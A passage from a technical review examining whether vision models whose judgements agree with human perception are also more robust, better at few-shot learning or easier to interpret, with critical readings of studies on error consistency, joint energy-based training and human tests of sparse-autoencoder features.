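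After controlling for ImageNet accuracy, squared distance had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24 with top-1 accuracy on the three shifted datasets. ImageNet accuracy alone had correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 with the same scores. Alignment was more predictive of one-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, explaining about 20% of the variation. The relation was weaker for photographs of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people had judged.

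The theory also assumes that disagreements occur at random. This assumption is important because which distinctions a model shares with people can evidently matter more than how many it shares. The naive and gLocal transforms gave CLIP almost the same alignment but very different few-shot accuracy, because the naive transform discarded fine distinctions.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that where high alignment can't be achieved, it may be better to avoid alignment. A comparison of existing models isn't enough to support this advice. Moving a particular model towards moderate alignment need not make it worse, since AligNet's unaligned teacher raised alignment only part of the way and still produced most of the gain in one-shot learning.

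### Qualities that rise together and qualities that conflict

Hesse and colleagues measured the widest range of qualities. Besides accuracy, shape bias and the three kinds of robustness, they included object focus (how little a model depends on the background), class balance (how evenly it performs across categories), calibration (how well its confidence matches its chance of being right) and model size. Their robustness scores are again relative to ordinary accuracy.

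Across the 326 models, most of these qualities rise together. More accurate models tend to have a stronger shape bias, better object focus and class balance, and greater robustness to attacks and distribution shift. Object focus is related to every quality except calibration, which is significantly related only to robustness to distribution shift, class balance and shape bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that there are few trade-offs and that developers can improve many qualities at once.

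Their matched comparisons show more conflict. The table gives average scores before and after a change in training, for models otherwise as similar as possible. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet. The "long recipe" combines 600 passes through the training images with stronger augmentation and other modern settings. Differences of a few hundredths are often not statistically significant.

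| Change in training | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Corruptions | Distribution shift | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, convolutional networks | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| ImageNet-21k, transformers | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.42 |
| Self-supervised learning, then fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
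| Labelled and unlabelled images | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.24 → 0.29 |
| Long recipe | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
| Images with captions | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.35 → 0.56 |

Self-supervised learning followed by fine-tuning improved every measure in the table except calibration, which got slightly worse. Training on captions had the largest benefit under distribution shift. On average, the caption-trained models were as accurate on sketches, silhouettes and similar images as on photographs, and they had a much stronger shape bias. But they were less accurate on ordinary photographs, less robust to attacks and much worse calibrated. Their accuracy was lower partly because, unlike the comparison models, they were not trained on ImageNet's labels and instead matched images to category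 names.

The results for the long recipe are extreme enough to need an independent check. A corruption score of 0.06 means the networks lost 94% of their accuracy, even though the test includes mild damage. Without any training on attacks, the networks had an adversarial score close to the 0.52 that adversarial training achieved. Hesse and colleagues suggest that long training moves images further from the boundaries between categories but makes the network more dependent on the training images.

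Hesse and colleagues did not measure interpretability, because the score would depend on the method used to explain each model. They did include 12 B-cos networks, whose design encourages the weights to line up with the input, making the networks' decisions easier to explain. Accuracy fell from 0.77 in the standard versions to 0.75 in the B-cos versions, the corruption score from 0.58 to 0.26, and the distribution-shift score from 0.56 to 0.46. Shape bias stayed at 0.27. For this design, at least, making networks more interpretable seems to reduce robustness much more than it reduces accuracy, and it does not make their use of shape more human-like.

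Some correlations also depend on the type of model. Across all models, adversarial robustness has no significant correlation with the other two kinds of robustness, but the correlations are negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers. The negative correlations appear only in convolutional networks trained on the smaller version of ImageNet. They may be partly due to networks trained with the long recipe, which score high under adversarial attack and very low on corruptions.

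### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose a person and two models each name the objects in ten silhouettes, and each gets seven right.

| Observer | Images missed | Accuracy (%) | Right-or-wrong outcomes shared with the person | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 8, 9, 10 | 70 | – | – |
| Model A | 1, 9, 10 | 70 | 8 of 10 | 0.52 |
| Model B | 1, 2, 3 | 70 | 4 of 10 | −0.43 |

Two observers who are each 70% accurate and whose errors are unrelated would match, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 58% of images. Models A and B are equally accurate, but Model A matches the person on more than 58% of images and Model B on fewer, because Model B fails on images the person finds easy.

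*More Accurate, Less Human* reports such differences in real models. It compares 45 models with human data from earlier experiments. Fifteen are image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, seven are open models that answer questions about images, and 23 are commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. In the silhouette task, the models sorted 80 filled outlines into 16 categories. Ten people had judged the same images, with an average accuracy of 71.9% and an average error consistency of 0.489 between pairs of people.

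Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those reached the human level of error consistency. The median for the other 30 was 78% of that level. A supervised ViT and GPT-5.5 were both 76.2% accurate, but their error consistency with people was 0.218 and 0.510, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest error consistency, 0.589, and was 77.5% accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 was more accurate, at 82.5%, but its error consistency was only 0.319.

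More accurate models were not generally less human-like, despite the paper's title. The rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was positive but only 0.38, so accuracy is a poor guide to human-likeness. Most of this correlation comes from weak models that score low on both measures. Among the 34 models more accurate than people, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.06.

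High accuracy also limits error consistency (κ), but not enough to explain the low scores. SigLIP had an accuracy of 83.8% and a κ of 0.365. A model with that accuracy could reach a κ of about 0.66 with one person of average accuracy if it made errors only on images the person also missed.

The number of models that match people is much less certain than the overall pattern. GPT-5.4 Pro is one of the four, with a score of 0.493, while Gemini 3 Flash falls just short of the threshold at 0.482, a negligible difference on 80 images. The encoders' answers also came from comparing each silhouette with category averages computed from other silhouettes, whereas the commercial models replied in text without such examples. The test images have been public for years, so some commercial models could have seen them in training.

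A model's performance on silhouettes is a poor guide to its performance on the other grouping tasks, which were picking the odd one out among three colours or three objects and counting the differently coloured groups of points in a chart. Rank correlations between the tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Among the encoders, DINOv2 matched human colour judgements most closely but was only average on objects, where CLIP was best. CLIP was unremarkable on colours. BEiT had the lowest error consistency on silhouettes of all 45 models but the highest accuracy at counting coloured groups.

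### Related models and combined scores

All four surveys treat each model as separate evidence, though many of the models are closely related. Hoak and colleagues' first sample includes nine versions of a network called ReAlnet, and Sucholutsky and Griffiths' sample includes about 40 versions of a transformer called XCiT. If one version is unusually human-like and robust, the others probably are too, so the survey may be counting a single coincidence many times.

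This can make a weak relation look well established. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that one measure of alignment has a correlation of 0.151 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, with a p-value of 0.001. That p-value is correct for 491 unrelated models. If the sample were only as informative as 50 unrelated models, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.3.

Training data and size can also make human-likeness and performance rise together, even if neither affects the other. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that pretraining on the larger ImageNet tended to raise both alignment and few-shot accuracy, as did training a network to imitate another. Size had less consistent effects. Deeper ResNets were more aligned but no better at few-shot learning, while in ResNet-RS, a later variant, extra depth had the opposite effect. In the grouping study, family and size vary together among the open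 models, and the sizes of the commercial models are secret.

Combining scores can also hide correlations between alignment and robustness. If robustness correlates at 0.4 with one benchmark and −0.4 with another, and the two benchmarks have equal variance, their average does not correlate with robustness. Hoak and colleagues found benchmarks with positive and negative correlations in every category, so the weak results for the averaged scores do not show that alignment is irrelevant to robustness.

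Hesse and colleagues rank models by a weighted average of all nine qualities, after expressing each score as a distance from the typical model. By default, the number of parameters counts as much as the three kinds of robustness together. A standard ResNet50 ranks 214th and a large CLIP model 243rd, although the CLIP model has a higher shape bias (0.60 against 0.22), adversarial score (0.32 against 0.03) and distribution-shift score (1.04 against 0.50). The CLIP model ranks lower mainly because it is large and poorly calibrated. The default ranking would mislead someone looking for a robust or human-like classifier, though users can change the weights.

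## Varying one training objective while the rest stays fixed

*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024) also compared existing models, testing three text-to-image generators used as classifiers against 52 discriminative models. The generators had a human-like shape bias and unusually human-like errors, but the resizing in Imagen showed that such differences need not come from the training objective. Chang Ortega and colleagues instead trained series of networks that differ mainly in one number, which sets the balance between predicting labels and modelling images. They measured alignment on six benchmarks and report that it always peaks between the two extremes.

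### One set of scores, two probabilities

The networks are joint energy-based models, a type introduced in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019). An ordinary classifier computes a score f(x)[y] for each category y of an image x. A joint energy-based model treats the negative of this score as an energy, E(x, y) = −f(x)[y], so a low energy means that the image and the label fit together well. The same scores then give two probabilities:

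p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′])

p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

The first is the usual probability of a category given the image, and the second is a density, which measures how probable the image itself is. The density is unnormalised because Z is a total over all possible images, which nobody can compute. The scores therefore show how many times more probable one image is than another, but not how probable either is.

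Ordinary training leaves the overall level of a classifier's scores free, because only the differences between scores affect the label probabilities. A joint energy-based model uses that level to represent how probable an image is. Suppose a network with two categories gives one photograph scores of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and another photograph scores of 5 and 3. Both photographs have a "cat" probability of 0.88. But the exponentials of the scores add up to 22.8 for the first (20.1 + 2.7) and 168.5 for the second (148.4 + 20.1), so the second photograph is 7.4 times as probable under the joint energy-based model.

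Chang Ortega and colleagues train the density by raising it for real images and lowering it for artificial ones to which the network currently assigns high probability. Without the artificial images, the network could reduce its loss by raising its scores for everything. The researchers make each artificial image by changing an earlier one in 20 small steps towards lower energy, adding random noise at each step.

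### The mixing weight

Training maximises

L = α · (‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖) · L_G + (1 − α) · L_D

where L_D is the average log probability of the correct labels and L_G is the average log density of the training images. A weight α of 0 trains the network only on labels, and a weight of 1 only on images.

The fraction in the formula is the ratio of the lengths of the two gradients, which determine how strongly each objective changes the network's parameters. These lengths can differ by orders of magnitude. If the image gradient were 100 times as long as the label gradient, a weight of 0.1 on the image objective would give the image and label objectives relative strengths of 10 and 0.9 without rescaling, but 0.1 and 0.9 with it. The ratio changes during training, and rescaling by its current value means that a weight of 0.5 gives both objectives equal strength at each step.

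The researchers trained Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network, at 11 weights from 0 to 1. They used ImageNet for four of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10 for human label uncertainty, and computer-generated surfaces for gloss. Networks share both an architecture and a dataset only within each of these three series.

### Results on the six benchmarks

The paper gives most scores only as points in plots, so the table describes some results in words.

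| Benchmark and measure | Best weight | Result at or near that weight | Labels only (0) | Images only (1) | Human reference | Runs per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity: agreement with choices | 0.6 | Higher than all baselines | Lower | Lower | 83% | 2 |
| Gloss: correlation with ratings | 0.5 | Higher than both earlier models | Lower | Lowest of the three | 1 (theoretical) | 2 |
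| Label uncertainty: cross-entropy, lower is better | 0.8 | Lowest | Higher | Higher | 0.55 | 3 |
| Altered images: error consistency | 0.5–0.6 | Below Imagen | Lower | Lower | 0.39 | 2 |
| Shape against texture: shape bias | 0.5–0.6 | Best hybrids close to 0.7 | Lower | Unreliable | 0.96 | 2 |
| Diagnostic regions: correlation with ClickMe maps | 0.3 | Highest | Lower | Lower | 1 | 2 |

The perceptual similarity benchmark, BAPPS, also tests whether a model's distances predict which distortions people fail to notice. The network with a weight of 0.6 scored 57.5% on this test, slightly below the best ordinary classifier's 58.4%.

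The gloss benchmark has 50 computer-generated surfaces, which 20 people rated from matte to glossy. A model's rating is the distance of its representation from a boundary between glossy and matte surfaces. In 2021, Storrs and colleagues found that a generative network, PixelVAE, predicted the human ratings better than a supervised ResNet, which seemed to favour generative learning. In the new series, the network trained only on labels did better than the one trained only on images, and the network at 0.5 beat both PixelVAE and the ResNet. Its lead over PixelVAE is more convincing than its lead over the ResNet because the researchers averaged each model's predictions over its training runs, which tends to reduce noise, and had ten runs for PixelVAE, two for each joint model and only one for the ResNet.

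To explain the generative objective's effect on shape bias, Chang Ortega and colleagues argue that a patch of fur may be enough to predict "cat", whereas an image is probable only if its parts form a coherent whole. They also changed the test images in small steps towards lower energy before classifying them. This raised the shape bias of networks with a weight of 0.3 or more and had almost no effect on the label-only network. However, the procedure also weakens fine texture, and blur alone had a similar effect in Wolff and colleagues' experiment. Testing the label-only network on similarly blurred images would show how much of the effect depends on the learned density.

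### Human uncertainty or lower confidence?

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced CIFAR-10H, the label uncertainty benchmark, in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They collected about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The score is the cross-entropy between the human label proportions and the model's probabilities, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to a label that people chose.

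A model can improve this score just by being less confident. Suppose 80% of people call an image a cat and 20% call it a dog. A model that assigns "cat" a probability of 99.9% has a cross-entropy of 1.38, one that assigns it 90% has 0.54, and one that matches the human split exactly has 0.50. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding extreme confidence. Joint training is known to reduce overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, Grathwohl and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier was far too confident, while the confidence of their joint model closely matched its accuracy. The peak at 0.8 could therefore reflect a general reduction in confidence more than better predictions of which images people find ambiguous.

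Peterson and colleagues compared fine-tuning on human labels with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels without using data on human uncertainty. In a DenseNet, cross-entropy was 0.59 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.36 with mixup and 0.32 with human labels. In a PyramidNet, the values were 0.51, 0.49 and 0.28. Softening labels without human data therefore provided most of the benefit in the DenseNet but very little in the PyramidNet. Lowering the label-only joint model's confidence by a constant factor would be a simple test of how much of its disadvantage comes from overconfidence.

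The reference of 0.55 is also not a limit, since a Wide ResNet that Peterson and colleagues trained on ordinary labels scored 0.46. A model could exceed the 83% for perceptual similarity too, as AligNet did with the odd-one-out ceiling. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) calculates the expected human score as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of people who choose one of the two patches. When four of five people choose the same patch, the expected human score is 0.68, but a model that chooses the majority's patch would score 0.80.

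### What the best alignment costs in accuracy

Chang Ortega and colleagues plot accuracy for gloss, CIFAR-10 and the altered images but don't give the values. Their text does not establish whether the best-aligned network is also the most accurate, or how many percentage points of accuracy separate it from the network trained only on labels.

The original joint models allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy falls when a classifier also learns to model the images. On CIFAR-10, Grathwohl and colleagues reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a standard Wide ResNet. But they had removed batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, and this alone lowered accuracy to 93.6%. Learning to model the images therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by only about 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, the joint model was two points less accurate than the same architecture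 trained only on labels. These models gave the two objectives equal weight without rescaling the gradients, so they do not correspond exactly to a weight of 0.5.

Chang Ortega and colleagues also left out batch normalisation, because it often prevented training from converging. Even their label-only network may therefore be less accurate than a standard one, and comparing networks within the series would not reveal that part of the loss in accuracy. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-Based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2023) still described a gap in accuracy between joint models and ordinary classifiers.

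Models can develop more human-like uncertainty without losing accuracy. When Peterson and colleagues trained eight architectures directly on the human labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar photographs. The networks also became more robust to adversarial attacks. This method needs dozens of human labels per image, whereas the joint models used none.

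### Is there a common optimum?

The best weights range from 0.3 to 0.8, so no single network in the experiment is the most human-like on every measure. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that tasks about categories favour a lower weight and tasks about the image itself a higher one, though they call this interpretation post hoc. The best weight of 0.8 comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the best weight of 0.3 from networks trained on ImageNet, so the data could explain the difference instead of the task. Among the four ImageNet benchmarks, which allow a fairer comparison, the best weight was 0.3 for diagnostic regions and 0.5 to 0.6 for the others.

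Shape bias rises steadily with the weight, which would put the most human-like usable network at 0.9 rather than between 0.5 and 0.6. The paper defines the best network by "the distance to the human reference in each benchmark's metric space". If this distance combines accuracy and shape bias, which the plot shows together, the optimum may be between 0.5 and 0.6 because accuracy falls at higher weights. The best network would then be a good compromise between the two.

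It is also unsurprising that the image-only network never ranks first, because it was trained without labels and its output scores don't correspond to particular categories. The paper calls its shape bias unreliable for this reason. The same objection applies to the label uncertainty and altered-image benchmarks, which also require category answers. Only the comparison with the label-only network is informative on these three benchmarks.

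Even if the weight had no effect, the best network would often fall between the extremes, because nine of the 11 weights do. Suppose every network were equally likely to be the best, except that the image-only one could not be the best on those three benchmarks. If the benchmarks were independent, all six optima would fall between the extremes about 40% of the time. A gradual rise and fall in scores across neighbouring weights is better evidence that the weight matters, and the paper describes this pattern for altered images and diagnostic regions. For gloss, networks near 0.5 were also the best or nearly the best with representations of four different sizes.

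The exact position of each peak is uncertain because most weights had only two training runs. The plots show one standard error on either side of the average. If the results are normally distributed, this band has only a 50% chance of containing the true average with two runs and a 58% chance with three. The experiment cannot reliably distinguish a weight of 0.5 from 0.6.

### Wide ResNets and compressed images

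*Text-to-Image Generation via Energy-Based CLIP* notes that joint models had not been successfully scaled to high-resolution data. Chang Ortega and colleagues therefore trained their joint models on codes for the ImageNet pictures instead of the full pictures. The codes came from a pretrained autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter code and can approximately rebuild the image from that code.

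All the ImageNet networks used the same autoencoder, so it cannot by itself explain the differences between weights, but it could affect where the peaks fall. If the code has lost some fine texture, the generative objective has less texture to model and may favour shape sooner. A label-only network trained directly on pixels was about as accurate as the one trained on codes, but this check did not cover alignment or the hybrid networks. The gloss and CIFAR-10 networks did not use the autoencoder but also had intermediate optima, which suggests that compression is not the general cause.

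Comparisons with published models are less controlled. For example, the diagnostic maps had to pass back through the autoencoder to become pixel maps, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the 84 classifiers that Fel and colleagues tested. Because the models were Wide ResNets, it is also unclear whether the generative objective would help transformers, or models at the high accuracies where agreement with ClickMe maps declines most steeply.

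### What changing one objective can establish

The gloss experiment shows the main advantage of this design. PixelVAE beat the supervised ResNet, but when the architecture and data were the same, the label-only network beat the image-only one. The earlier result therefore does not show that generative learning is better in general. The matched comparison does not show that it is worse either, because energy-based training is only one way to model images and may be a poor one. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists unstable training and poor image quality among the weaknesses of joint models.

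Some training details also changed along with the weight. The ImageNet networks with weights of 0.7 or more took longer to converge and trained for up to five days instead of four. For gloss and CIFAR-10, the researchers chose the image-only network's final checkpoint by the quality of the images it generated. These differences could matter, since Kumar and colleagues found that training length alone changes agreement on BAPPS.

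Even a perfectly controlled comparison would not show how the generative objective raises alignment. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that joint training resembles adversarial training, because both use gradients to construct images and then train the network to respond to them less strongly. Adversarial training also improves agreement with ClickMe maps. The gain on diagnostic regions could therefore come from a smoother response to small changes in the image, even if the network has not learned a good model of images. Comparing the joint models with label-only networks of matched accuracy, trained with increasing amounts of adversarial training, would help separate these explanations.

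## Testing with people whether a model's features can be understood

One hope is that a vision model with more human-like judgements is also easier to understand, but the experiments described so far did not test this. A direct test is to show people what one internal feature of a network responds to and ask them to predict that feature's response to a new image. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested nine networks this way and found that larger and more accurate ones were no easier to understand. Other researchers later found a flaw in the task, used a new task to compare six transformers, and tested a model before and after alignment. In this section, alignment means agreement with human similarity judgements unless the text specifies agreement on image regions.

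### Choosing between two images

Zimmermann and colleagues tested individual units, such as the channels of convolutional networks (a channel is the output of one filter across the image). For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The examples were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images computed to produce an extreme response. About 30 people judged each of the 767 units, and 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

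The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, an almost ten-year-old design with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, which has 89 million. Two were CLIP models trained on 400 million captioned images. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. No network was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. Neither a network's ImageNet accuracy nor its result on a benchmark of agreement with human decisions predicted how well people did. With synthetic examples, people's scores even fell somewhat as ImageNet accuracy rose. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect differences of ten percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller effect of scale.

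One benefit of adversarial training was that people understood a robust ResNet-50 significantly better than an ordinary one when they saw synthetic examples. This fits with robust networks having more sensible-looking gradients, because researchers make synthetic examples by following the gradient. Photographs were far more helpful, even for the robust network.

A score of 80% also makes the units seem easier to understand than they are, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's responses. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly but had little idea how it behaved otherwise.

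### Solving the task by elimination

Participants can sometimes choose correctly without understanding the unit. Suppose all nine weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs. Participants can then pick the other photograph by elimination, whatever the unit responds to.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for two of the nine networks. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32 (51.3 to 55.9).

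In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32 and reverses their ranking.

However, the reversal depends on how the scores are corrected. If people who understand a unit always answer correctly, and everyone else does as well as the people in the control, the share who understand is (83 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6), or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. The control shows that raw scores from this task are not comparable between networks, but it does not establish which of the two is easier to understand.

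### Features instead of neurons

Colin and colleagues also stopped testing individual neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping patterns of activity. For example, one neuron might respond to wheels and dogs' noses, and another to wheels and clocks. The pattern across both neurons still has a simple meaning, because both are active for a wheel, only the first for a nose, and only the second for a clock.

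A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that looks for such patterns. It approximates each representation e as

e ≈ b + Σ zₖ dₖ

where b is a constant, each dₖ is a pattern across the neurons, and zₖ is how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the approximation accurate while allowing only a few of the zₖ to differ from zero. For most of the models, Colin and colleagues used 7,680 patterns, ten times the number of neurons, and allowed at most 38 to be active in any image patch. Each pattern counts as one feature.

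To choose features that matter for classification, they then trained a linear probe on ImageNet, took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes, and selected the three features that contributed most to the probe's prediction for each photograph. This gave each model 1,677 trials and between 545 and 1,305 different features. This method may favour supervised transformers, which were trained to predict category labels, over models trained on captions or unlabelled images.

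### Pointing and describing

Both new tasks begin with the same explanation of a feature, which consists of a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature responds. The heatmaps come from RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the response changes.

In the pointing task, participants see a new photograph and click where they expect the feature to respond. The score, called localizability, depends on the heatmap value at that point. If p is the share of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and m is the same share for the average value, the score is

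s = 0.5 × p / m if p < m, and

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

On a map with one small bright spot, 80% of the pixels might lie below the average, so m is 0.8. A click at the 90th percentile then scores 0.75, and one at the 40th percentile scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but 0.5 is the score for clicking on a pixel of average value, and random clicks can average less. On the map with the bright spot, random clicks would average 0.35, because 80% would land on pixels below the average value and score 0.25 on average, while the rest would average 0.75. The scale therefore slightly underrates features that respond in a small area.

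A more serious problem is that people could do well by clicking on the main object without understanding the feature. This would raise the baseline for a network whose features usually respond to the main object, much as ResNet-50 had a higher baseline in the forced-choice task. Colin and colleagues did not report a version of the pointing task with uninformative examples, so the size of this effect is unknown.

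In the describing task, participants write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The plausibility score is the CLIP similarity between the description and small crops around the places where the feature responds most. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, compared with an average of 0.19 when descriptions were paired with crops from a different feature. The agreement score uses a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

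### Six transformers compared

The study tested two supervised transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, and four foundation models of about the same size as ViT-B. About 440 people took part, and the 377 who passed the quality checks gave about 13,400 answers. The last three rows of the table show the accuracy and alignment of the same six models, as reported in a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* Coarse alignment is agreement with odd-one-out choices from THINGS, and fine alignment is agreement with the NIGHTS judgements about pose, layout and similar details.

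| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 78.2 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
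| Coarse alignment (%) | 47.5 | 50.6 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 50.7 | 40.8 |
| Fine alignment (%) | 85.2 | 83.9 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 85.1 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on localizability and on both description scores. Its lead in localizability ranged from 6 points over CLIP and DINOv3 to 15 over DINOv2. People's confidence was a poor measure of their understanding, since they were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest localizability and the least agreement between descriptions.

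The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the method used to make the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B had 73.8%, DINOv3 72.4% and CLIP 72.2%. ViT-S fell to 69.2%, below both foundation models. ViT-B still came first and SigLIP was still near the bottom, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

The results could also depend on the autoencoder. When Colin and colleagues trained a second one from a different random start, about 80% of ViT-B's features reappeared, but only half of CLIP's and DINOv3's did. When they counted only the features that reappeared, no model's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points, and the supervised models stayed ahead.

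Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) give more reason for caution in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They tested sparse autoencoders with an automated describing task. A language model reads captions for 16 parts of each image, along with the feature's response to each part, and infers what the feature represents. It then predicts the feature's responses to parts of other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and were not closely related to standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as how accurately it reconstructs the representations or how few features it uses at once.

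On this test, DINOv2 outscored a standard ViT in eight of nine combinations of autoencoder and dataset, the opposite of what Colin and colleagues found with people. The scores were close on two of three datasets for the autoencoders with the fewest active features, which are most like the ones Colin and colleagues used. The automated test misses any visual detail that the captions leave out, and Chiaburu and colleagues compared it with people on only two features. The experiment with people is therefore better evidence, but its ranking of the models may not hold for every autoencoder.

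### Is capability unrelated to interpretability?

Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's performance and the interpretability of its features are largely unrelated. The table shows how several properties of the six models correlate with the three interpretability scores. Asterisks mark correlations that the paper reports with p < 0.05. Locality is the degree to which a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image.

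| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Telling which patches belong to the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |
| Coarse alignment (THINGS) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Coarse alignment (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fine alignment (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
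| Fine alignment (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Agreement with people on image regions | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

None of the correlations with performance is significant, but with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant. The correlation between accuracy and localizability is −0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relation or a moderate benefit. All six estimates for classification and segmentation are negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. They come from the same six models, so they are not independent, but they suggest a trade-off more than no relation.

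Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice task and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. In this much larger comparison, models that classified images more accurately did have less interpretable units on average, and the same relation appeared during the training of individual models. The automated scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's average scores for the models in the 2023 study, and 0.80 with their scores for individual units.

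However, the automated version can also succeed by elimination. It uses DreamSim, the similarity measure built on NIGHTS, to compare each new photograph with both sets of examples. Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to the strongly activating examples and 0.2 to the weakly activating ones, which all show corn. The wrong photograph also shows corn, and its similarities are 0.2 and 0.8. The program subtracts the second similarity from the first, which gives 0.1 for the correct photograph and −0.6 for the wrong one. Of the 0.7 difference, 0.6 comes from recognising the corn. A close match with people's scores does not remove the problem, because people used elimination too. If elimination works less often for the units of accurate models, it could produce some of the negative relation.

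A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is therefore plausible but not established. If it exists, it is not strict, since DINOv2 and DINOv3 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy but DINOv3's localizability is 8.6 points higher.

### Local features and broad categories

Of the properties in the table, locality has the strongest correlations with localizability and plausibility, while coarse alignment on THINGS correlates slightly more strongly with agreement. Colin and colleagues measure it with the Hoyer index,

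H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

where xᵢ is the heatmap value at pixel i and n is the number of pixels. For a map of four pixels, H is 1 if only one pixel is active, 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are. A local feature might respond only to a dog's ear, which is easy to point to and name. A diffuse one might respond to the dog, the lawn and the fence, so people have to guess what these have in common.

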